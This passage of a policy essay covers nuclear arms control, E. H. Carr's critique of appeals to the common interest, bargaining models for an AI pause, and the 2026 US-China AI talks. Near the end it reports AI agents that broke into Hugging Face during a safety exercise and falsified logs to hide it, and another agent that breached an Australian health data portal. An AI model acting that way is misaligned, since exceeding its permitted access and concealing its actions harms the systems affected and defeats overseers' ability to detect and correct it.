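The author expects the same pattern with climate engineering. Spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere could hold temperatures down, which would tempt governments to keep burning fuel. If a war or pandemic later stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very fast. AI might follow the same pattern if each more powerful system brought large profits and nobody knew which one would be uncontrollable.

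Walker (2020) prefers to call nuclear weapons "embedded", and thinks that saying so plainly would make it harder for governments to hide behind vague promises of disarmament. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, adds that the weapons have become part of how nuclear states see themselves. A government might therefore resist disarmament even if it would make the country safer. This may explain some of the attachment, but South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, when it no longer saw much need for them.

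### Agreements that left the bomb in place

Rivals did agree on smaller things. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout was reaching each country's own people, so each gained by stopping. The ban was also easy to check, because other countries could detect an explosion in the air from far away. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they needed, so they left those tests out. Most American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty, underground. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

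Limits on arsenals began with the SALT I agreement in 1972. They were easier to accept than abolition because small violations mattered less. Twenty hidden bombs add almost nothing to an arsenal of thousands, but they might let their owner dominate a rival that had none. More weapons are also worth less to a country once it is sure it can hit back after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar levelling off in the military value of AI, so limits on AI might be harder to keep.

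The deepest cuts followed the meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik the next year they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now.

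Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the Geneva statement with helping to make those treaties possible. It may have helped, but Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending and end the confrontation with the West. The leaders of five nuclear powers made the same statement in January 2022, but it had no such effect. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and made nuclear threats during the war.

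### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than any nuclear agreement between the superpowers, because it banned a whole class of weapon. It is probably the closest of Sears's three cases to a success by his standard. But the great powers gave up less than it seems. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. They were unreliable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban also discouraged poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

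The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

The convention achieved something, since the United States did destroy its stockpile and most countries never built one. But the Soviet programme shows that a government may break a treaty that protects its own people if it thinks a rival is cheating or hopes to gain an advantage. Some Soviet officials apparently did not believe that the Americans had stopped. They were wrong, but without inspections the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

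### The end of American and Russian limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

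President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. China refuses to join because the United States and Russia have far more. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives estimates of about 4,000 warheads for each of them, with around 1,700 deployed. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States, partly because it left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia wants any broader treaty to cover Britain and France.

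This is much like the bargaining problem that Fearon described. Each government says it wants limits, but each wants different ones and loses little by holding out for another year. In August 2026 a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026, roughly "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"). By late September talks on a replacement still had not begun. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, DeCamp (2026) quotes Putin's spokesman as saying that negotiations would be slow even once they started.

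On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their statement, which repeats the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that the leaders set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit to a treaty. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, although China is building more of them.

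Sears had identified these three countries as the only ones among eight leading states that could threaten humanity's survival by themselves. Their agreement on the danger is therefore welcome, but so far it consists only of a sentence and a promise to talk.

### Did the bomb keep the peace?

The best argument for keeping nuclear weapons is that they have prevented a third world war. Great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent more than forty years as enemies, with armies facing each other across Germany, and never fought openly on a large scale. Both governments knew that a war could destroy them, which gave them a strong reason to keep crises from escalating.

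Deterrence probably made war between the great powers less likely, though nobody can say by how much. Memories of the Second World War, the division of Europe and American alliances may also have helped. Nuclear weapons also created dangers, most obviously in 1962, when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba and came close to war with the United States over them. Critics such as Lewis-Jones think the world survived partly by luck.

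The long peace is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Both superpowers have had the bomb for 77 years. The table shows, for three constant levels of risk, the chance that they would have avoided nuclear war for that long and the chance of at least one such war over the next century.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of avoiding it for 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
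|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record makes a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe, but it can't rule out 1%. The risk is also much higher during a war between nuclear powers. Lewis-Jones cites an exercise in which teams played out a war between the United States and China over Taiwan 15 times. Three of the games ended in large nuclear attacks, with hundreds of millions of casualties. Players do not face the consequences that real leaders would, so the one-in-five rate is not a forecast, but the exercise suggests that such a war would be hard to control.

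Whether deterrence is worth the risk depends on how bad its failure would be. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a war as deadly as the Second World War would kill about 70 million people once every fifty years, an average of 1.4 million deaths a year. If deterrence prevented all of those wars, and a nuclear war would kill 360 million people, deterrence would save lives as long as the yearly chance of nuclear war was below about 0.4%. If nuclear winter raised the death toll to 5 billion, the chance would have to be below about 0.03%, or one in 3,600. Nobody knows the risk well enough to be confident it is that low. If the more severe climate estimates are right, relying on deterrence forever looks like a bad bet for humanity as a whole.

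A government that cares only about its own country over the next decade may reach a different answer. Suppose it sees a 3% chance of nuclear war if both sides stay armed, and counts such a war as a loss of 100. Its expected loss from staying armed is 3. If both sides promise to disarm, its rival might secretly keep some bombs and dominate it, a loss of 40. The government would prefer disarmament only if it thought the chance of cheating was below 7.5%. If it also expected disarmament to add a 10% chance of a conventional war, with a loss of 20, the chance of cheating would have to be below 2.5%.

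A rival that makes the same calculation will stay armed too. Both governments consider nuclear war the worst outcome and would gladly sign a statement that nobody can win one. They may also agree to arms limits, hotlines and a test ban, which reduce the danger without leaving either side defenceless. But their common interest in avoiding nuclear war doesn't give either of them enough reason to give up the bomb.

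## Does an appeal to the common interest favour the states already on top?

Countries with and without nuclear weapons mostly agree that a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, but they disagree about who should give up what to prevent one. This disagreement fits the historian E. H. Carr's argument in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that talk of a common interest tends to serve the countries that already have most of what they want.

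### Carr's argument

Carr was writing about the years between the world wars, when supporters of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, hoped that reason and public opinion would prevent another war. They believed that all states shared an interest in peace. *E.H. Carr*, an article in The National Interest, lists this belief among the "dangerous utopian fallacies" that Carr attacked. On their view, a government that threatened the peace had to be irrational or wicked, so nobody needed to ask whether it had a grievance.

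Carr traced the belief in a common interest to economics. His chapter *The Harmony of Interests* discusses why people should put the community's interest before their own. Followers of Adam Smith answered that people who pursue their own interests in a free market also serve everyone else's. Carr replied that this worked only if one left out the weak, who lost the competition. British statesmen of the nineteenth century then applied the same idea to countries. An E-International Relations article on liberal internationalism notes that they were convinced free trade made the whole world prosperous because it made Britain prosperous. Countries whose first factories had to compete with British ones had reason to doubt this.

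The argument about peace has the same form. *The Twenty Years' Crisis Precis*, Domsalla's student summary for a US military strategy course, quotes the central passage, in which some nations want to keep the status quo without fighting and others want to change it without fighting. Suppose one country holds a province that another claims, and both want to avoid war. They could do so if the first country kept the province or if it handed it over. An appeal to peace favours neither solution, but in practice it helps the country that holds the province, because that country gets its way if nothing happens.

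Carr called the harmony of interests an "ingenious moral device" that privileged groups use "in perfect sincerity". They ask everyone to make sacrifices for the existing order and rarely notice that it suits them best. He proposed that those who benefit most from an order make enough concessions that those who benefit least can tolerate it.

It is hard to know how much to concede, or to whom, because concessions can satisfy a state that wants a tolerable place in the world but only strengthen one that wants to dominate it. Carr's first edition described the talks before the Munich agreement of 1938 as the nearest recent approach to peaceful change. Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in that agreement, and he occupied most of the rest within six months. Carr dropped the passage from the next edition.

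### When the alternative is extinction

Carr could call the common interest in peace partly an illusion because a dissatisfied country might gain from a war. That part of his argument fails for existential risk, since no country could gain from extinction.

His point about terms still holds. All nations share an interest in avoiding extinction, but many arrangements would avoid it, and each would leave some countries better placed than others. If every state stopped AI development tomorrow, the United States would keep its lead. A leading state that proposed this might present it as simple prudence, much as British statesmen presented free trade.

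A warning can be true even if it suits the person who gives it. But a weaker country that hears about a danger mainly from the leading states can reasonably ask whether those states would accept the same limits themselves.

### Fighting over the terms

Suppose two states, A and B, are considering two treaties. Either treaty would remove a danger, and removing it is worth 4 to each state. A's preferred treaty also shifts 2 from B to A, and B's preferred treaty shifts 2 from A to B. Each state decides before the talks whether to insist on its own treaty or to accept either one. If both would accept either, they choose a treaty by coin toss and gain 4 each on average. The table lists A's gain first.

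| | B accepts either treaty | B insists on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts either treaty | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| A insists on its own | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both states prefer either treaty to none, but they may still end up with none, because this is a game of Chicken. The game has two equilibria in which one state gives way, and a third in which neither can predict the other and each insists half the time. In the third, they fail to agree a quarter of the time, and each gains 3 on average, less than it would get from a coin toss between the treaties.

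In that third equilibrium, the chance that a state insists equals the amount in dispute divided by the value of removing the danger. If removing the danger were worth 20 instead of 4, each state would insist only 10% of the time, and the talks would fail 1% of the time. A greater danger makes states more willing to give way, as advocates of cooperation hope. But the most dangerous technologies may also be the most valuable to lead in. If the amount in dispute also rose, from 2 to 10, the talks would again fail a quarter of the time.

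Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that scholars of cooperation had concentrated on how states can reach an agreement that benefits everyone. They had paid too little attention to conflicts over which of many such agreements to choose, which was often the harder problem. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements under which no state can do better without another doing worse, and Krasner found that power largely determined where on it states ended up. A powerful state can decide who takes part in the talks, move first so that others must adapt, or use threats and rewards to change what the others stand to gain.

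The allocation of radio frequencies and satellite orbits shows what weaker states can do when shared rules favour the powerful. Two satellites that use the same frequency from nearby positions interfere with each other, so every country needs an agreed allocation. Rich countries preferred first come, first served because they had the satellites. Poorer countries feared that no good positions would be left for them. They had votes in the International Telecommunication Union, which sets the rules, and in 1988 they won a plan that reserved at least one orbital position for every country. They failed to win a right to stop foreign satellites from photographing their territory without permission. Satellite owners could take the pictures anyway, and the principles that the United Nations adopted in 1986 do not require consent.

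### When a rival's gain is a reason to refuse

A state that gains from a treaty may still reject it if a rival would gain more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988. If a state gains V and its partner gains W, the state values the agreement at

V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much it minds falling behind. Grieco expected k to be larger between old enemies, and larger over weapons than over trade.

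B's preferred treaty in the example gives A 2 and B 6, so A values it at 2 − 4k. If k is above 0.5, A would rather have no treaty, even though it would be safer with one. If B makes a side payment of 1 to A, the gains become 3 and 5, and A accepts unless k is above 1.5. Removing the danger helps both states equally, so the gap between their gains comes entirely from the treaty's terms.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that concern about relative gains matters most when only two states count. Suppose there are ten equally important states, and A and B sign a treaty that gives A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 6, while the other eight gain nothing. A falls 4 behind B, but the other nine states gain only about 0.7 on average, so A moves ahead of most of the world. A state with many possible rivals therefore has less reason to refuse a good deal with one of them. Snidal's argument is less reassuring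 about AI, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and compare themselves mainly with each other.

Robert Powell argued, also in 1991, that a state should mind a rival's gain because the rival might use it in a war. Suppose two states share something worth 100 equally, and a treaty would raise one state's chance of winning all of it by force from 50% to 60%. War would then bring that state 10 more on average than peace, before subtracting its losses from fighting. If those losses would be only 5, it would attack, so its rival should refuse the treaty. If they would be 30, it would not attack, and the rival can ignore the other state's larger gain and enjoy its own.

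Nuclear weapons make war between great powers extremely destructive, so by Powell's reasoning these states should care less than others about relative gains. Their arms talks show that they still worry about such gains, perhaps because they are unsure that deterrence will last. They would have good reason to worry if AI let a state disarm a nuclear rival without suffering much harm itself, though James Fearon doubts that it would.

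### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides countries into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *The NPT After New York*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, calls this exchange the treaty's core transaction.

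The five have kept some parts of the bargain much better than others.

| What the other members wanted | What has happened |
|---|---|
| No further spread of the bomb | Israel, India and Pakistan stayed outside and have weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Works relatively well, under inspection |
| Disarmament by the five | Large American and Russian cuts after the Cold War, but no current negotiations |
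| An end to test explosions | Nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, have still not ratified the test ban treaty as they must before it takes effect |
| A Middle East without weapons of mass destruction | No agreement |

The five gave up fairly little by sharing reactor technology and sometimes made money from it, whereas disarmament would have reduced their power. Carr would have predicted this pattern, though the treaty has also protected the weaker members. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer states have the bomb than analysts in the 1960s feared. Most countries worry more about a neighbour with nuclear weapons than about a distant great power that already has them. They gain from the treaty even if the five never disarm, which explains both why they have stayed in it and why they find it hard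 to make the five keep their promise.

The other members gave up some of their leverage in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. They extended it permanently, and the five nuclear powers made further promises, including support for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) lists the later promises, 13 practical steps towards disarmament agreed in 2000 and a 64-point action plan agreed in 2010. By then the five no longer had to fear that the treaty would lapse if they did nothing.

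### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. At their meeting in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members.

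Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conference deadlocked over one regional issue, as it did in 2015 and 2022, and that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops occupied. Ankit Panda gives a broader diagnosis in *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026). He describes the treaty as "not broken, but bent", and mainly blames the growing discord among Russia, the United States and China.

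The quarrel over Iran explains why there was no final document, but not why the draft was so weak. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, reports that the five nuclear states removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, leaving a call for "constructive dialogue" that might help later. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START had also disappeared. Even if Iran and the United States had settled their quarrel, the other members would have had to choose between a very weak promise and another failure.

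The five agreed on this even though they were divided on nearly everything else. Whatever they think of one another, they share an interest in keeping their special status. The other members did have one success, though only in the draft's wording. Most of them insisted as a group that it keep its support for the test ban treaty, and their refusal to give way overcame strong American opposition.

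The attacks on Iran also affected what countries without the bomb think they get from the bargain. SIPRI (2026) argues that the war of June 2025 showed how vulnerable such states are to attack by nuclear-armed ones. Iran is an awkward example, since the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found it was breaking its inspection agreement. But a government that has kept its promises may still notice that Israel and the United States attacked Iran, which had no bomb, and have been much more careful with North Korea, which has one. BASIC, a British research group, thinks states increasingly treat the treaty's linked obligations as separate. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026) found that the divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses had all persisted.

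### A ban written by countries without the bomb

Many non-nuclear states lost patience well before 2026. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids every member to make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

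Unlike the NPT, the prohibition treaty has one class of member. Austria, Mexico, South Africa and other countries campaigned for it by arguing that a nuclear war would harm people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in it. Carr's argument therefore needs qualifying, because here the weaker states appealed to the common interest. Such an appeal favours the strong when it asks everyone to leave things as they are, but weaker states can also use it when the danger comes from something only the strong possess.

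The campaign to ban nuclear weapons gave weaker states a better argument but very little bargaining power. States that never wanted these weapons give up almost nothing by joining a ban, and the states that do want them can stay out. Supporters hope the ban will make nuclear weapons shameful to own, as earlier treaties helped to do for landmines and chemical weapons, but that may take decades, if it happens. So far the nuclear-armed states have mostly responded by modernising their arsenals.

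### Who speaks for humanity?

Nathan Sears proposed that governments try to secure humankind as they now try to secure the nation. National security allows a government to take exceptional measures against a threat to the country's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, welcome Sears's attempt but doubt that anyone can apply this way of thinking to the whole planet without carrying over its dangers.

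They object that treating humanity as a single endangered group hides how unequally countries are exposed to a danger and how unequally they helped to create it. They also distinguish a threat, which is close and has an obvious cause, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. An emergency over a threat can end, but there is always another risk, so emergency powers might become permanent. Their example is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers constant surveillance of everyone as protection against people who might use dangerous technology.

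Critics' most serious objection is that someone has to decide what humanity's safety requires, and the powerful are likely to do the deciding. Existential security could then become the work of "a global security elite" within the present hierarchy of states. Past empires also claimed to act for humanity and civilisation. The attacks on Iran lend the worry some support, because nuclear-armed states used force in the name of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. SIPRI thinks the war helped make "preventive" force seem normal.

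Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same whether it protects a nation or humankind, and Hobson and Corry are right that this needs an argument. But his work also suggests a reply, because a policy that applied his standard would first restrict the United States, Russia and China, the three states he identified as able to threaten everyone's survival. Refusing to talk about humanity's interests would not take decisions about human survival away from these states, since they already make those decisions in the name of national interest.

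The reply is less convincing about who would enforce such a policy. Sears concluded that extraordinary action requires agreement among the great powers, which leaves the decision with the states that most need restraining. His standard would protect weaker states only if they could hold the great powers to it.

### What an AI pause would mean for everyone else

Countries with no chance of building superintelligence have a clear reason to want a pause. If an uncontrolled system would harm everyone, they face that harm without the gains from building it. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100. By the earlier break-even formula, a leader that expects to gain 10 from success wants a general pause when the chance of catastrophe is above about 9%, while a country that expects to gain only 1 wants a pause when the chance is above about 1%.

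A poor country might expect to gain much more than that from AI that could diagnose disease or teach children. If so, it would care a great deal about what the pause covers. The rules also differ in how they affect its position. In the table, where all the figures are invented, the leader starts with an AI capability of 100 and a middle power with 40. Without limits, each would double its capability over five years.

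| Rule | Leader after five years | Middle power after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 200 | 80 |
| Everyone stops where they are | 100 | 40 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 80, and eventually 100 |
| Only the present leader may continue | 200 | 40 |

A standstill, which holds each country at its current level, preserves the present gap, while a common ceiling lets other countries catch up. A rule that restricted only the countries behind would resemble the NPT, which let the existing nuclear states go on building. A middle power should strongly prefer the ceiling, but a leader may prefer the standstill because it keeps its lead. The ceiling also allows more countries to come close to the dangerous level, so inspectors would have more to watch. All sides could therefore want a pause but fail to agree on its terms. The model of an AI race described earlier suggests that the weaker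 of two rivals may be harder to persuade, and a standstill would give it another reason to refuse.

Most governments have so far asked for access to AI. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese-led UN General Assembly resolution calling for help with AI skills and infrastructure. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since proposed a $3 billion global fund for this purpose. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies. Kazakhstan, which gave up the world's fourth-largest nuclear arsenal after the Soviet Union collapsed, raised the risks of AI at the 2026 NPT conference.

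Middle powers have already seen how a country leading in AI might favour some states over others. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted eighteen close partners, but not many other countries, including Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect. China objects to American chip controls for similar reasons, though it does so as a rival.

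In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues use the term "Vassal's Wager" for the course open to a middle power if nobody restrains the AI race. The country allies itself with one superpower, hopes that this superpower wins, and then hopes that the winner respects its independence. It has little control over either outcome, and the alliance doesn't protect it if the winner loses control of its AI. A pause could well be better for the country, even on poor terms.

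An essay from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) in Singapore warns against expecting middle powers to be more generous than great powers. It argues that middle powers are able to contribute to global public goods but will do so only if they gain. The essay recommends coalitions of willing countries, such as the twelve in a Pacific trade agreement that the United States abandoned, and the more than 50 that use a substitute appeals process for World Trade Organization disputes because the usual one no longer works. It also argues that rivals sometimes cooperate inadvertently, as when competition between countries sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. This does not apply well to superintelligence, because the competition is itself a source of the danger.

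Unlike a trade agreement, a pause in AI cannot work without the United States. But the leaders depend on some middle powers for hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. If such countries acted together, they could bargain for better terms by offering or withholding supplies. Each would lose sales and risk American or Chinese retaliation, so they too would be reluctant to go first.

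The leading states could also compensate others for cooperating, as rich countries did through the ozone fund. They could offer free use of AI systems below the limit, computing time for researchers, a share of the revenue, or seats on the inspection body. Suppose a pause would give a middle power safety worth 3 but deprive it of development worth 5. It would join for any compensation worth more than 2. If the leading states only promised to compensate it later, and it saw a 20% chance that they would keep their word, the promised compensation would have to be worth more than 10. Given the NPT's record, such countries have good reason to ask for compensation at the start.

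The form of compensation also matters. A leading state that hands over chips or complete AI models cannot easily take them back, which makes the compensation reliable but spreads the technology the pause is meant to contain. Access over the internet is safer, but the owner can cut it off in a dispute. A middle power might accept such access if several countries ran the data centres jointly and no single government could switch them off.

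The members of a pause could avoid the mistake of 1995 by making it expire after, say, five years unless most of them renewed it. Leading states that had not met their obligations by then would risk losing the agreement. But the threat would work only if the other members were willing to let the pause lapse, and countries with no AI programme of their own might be the most afraid of that.

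## What have the United States and China done about advanced AI?

Nearly all of the most advanced AI companies are American or Chinese, so a pause in AI development would depend mainly on those two countries. In 2026 their governments agreed to warn each other about AI accidents and to keep discussing the risks, but neither agreed to slow down.

### The agreements of 2026

Officials from the Biden administration and China discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but never held a second round of talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials thought the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses in AI.

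The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited a briefing by China's commerce ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting in November.

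Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House described this agreement in similar terms, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not necessarily about systems far more capable than humans. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

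In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

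Some Chinese negotiators apparently wanted something more precise. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved on the Chinese side in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly "What the US-China AI dialogue will discuss in November"). The commentary lists three aims. The two countries would agree on what counts as a serious risk. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that didn't. They would also give other countries more of a say.

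Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but don't seem to have settled any of this. Trump said afterwards that some minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Bessent did announce one result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put the new understanding in writing. China's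 foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control, and named no limits on military systems. The article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on volny.centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

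The dialogue may have met again in November, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced that it did. The Taiwanese news site udn reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, and the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described it as planned on 24 November.

### Why each side would want a warning

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA gives both as examples of incidents that the American and Chinese governments might want to tell each other about.

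The Australian case matters more for diplomacy because the agent crossed a border. Australia, a close American ally, had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the same agent had entered a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government could convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

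Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to want warnings. The incidents gave officials something specific to plan for, but can't have prompted the talks, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold them.

A country may want to receive warnings but not send them. Suppose (with invented figures) that an American AI agent accidentally damages a Chinese network. If the United States says nothing and China traces the damage, China assumes it was an attack and retaliates, and the United States loses 50. If the United States reports the accident, it loses 5 through embarrassment and exposed secrets. There is also a 10% chance that China disbelieves the report and retaliates anyway, which adds 5 to the loss on average.

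| Chance that China traces the damage | Average cost of silence | Average cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 |

The United States should report the accident if the chance of discovery is above 20% and hide it if the chance is lower. China would face the same choice over its own accidents. Each side would mostly receive warnings about incidents it would probably have discovered anyway. These warnings would still help by explaining what had happened before anyone retaliated, but many smaller failures would go unreported. Over repeated dealings, governments could report more accidents if they expected to receive fewer warnings after hiding one.

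A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If those agents had attacked a Chinese company, Washington could hardly have explained the attack to Beijing before then. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system.

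Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In a crisis, it may be hard to tell them apart. A government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim that an AI agent had escaped. An honest government might have to hand over logs that showed how its most advanced systems worked in order to be believed. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how well the two sides protected such information.

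An emergency line also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Their armed forces have been rebuilding that habit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe military encounters. They were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the American government had slowed it.

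### Chips and the American lead

When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

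The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a step below its most advanced products. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules. The change was aimed partly at data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not buy. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. So the Treasury, which Bessent heads, was leading the AI talks with China while helping to limit China's access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

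Amodei wanted the United States to slow AI development while staying ahead of China. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) had three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

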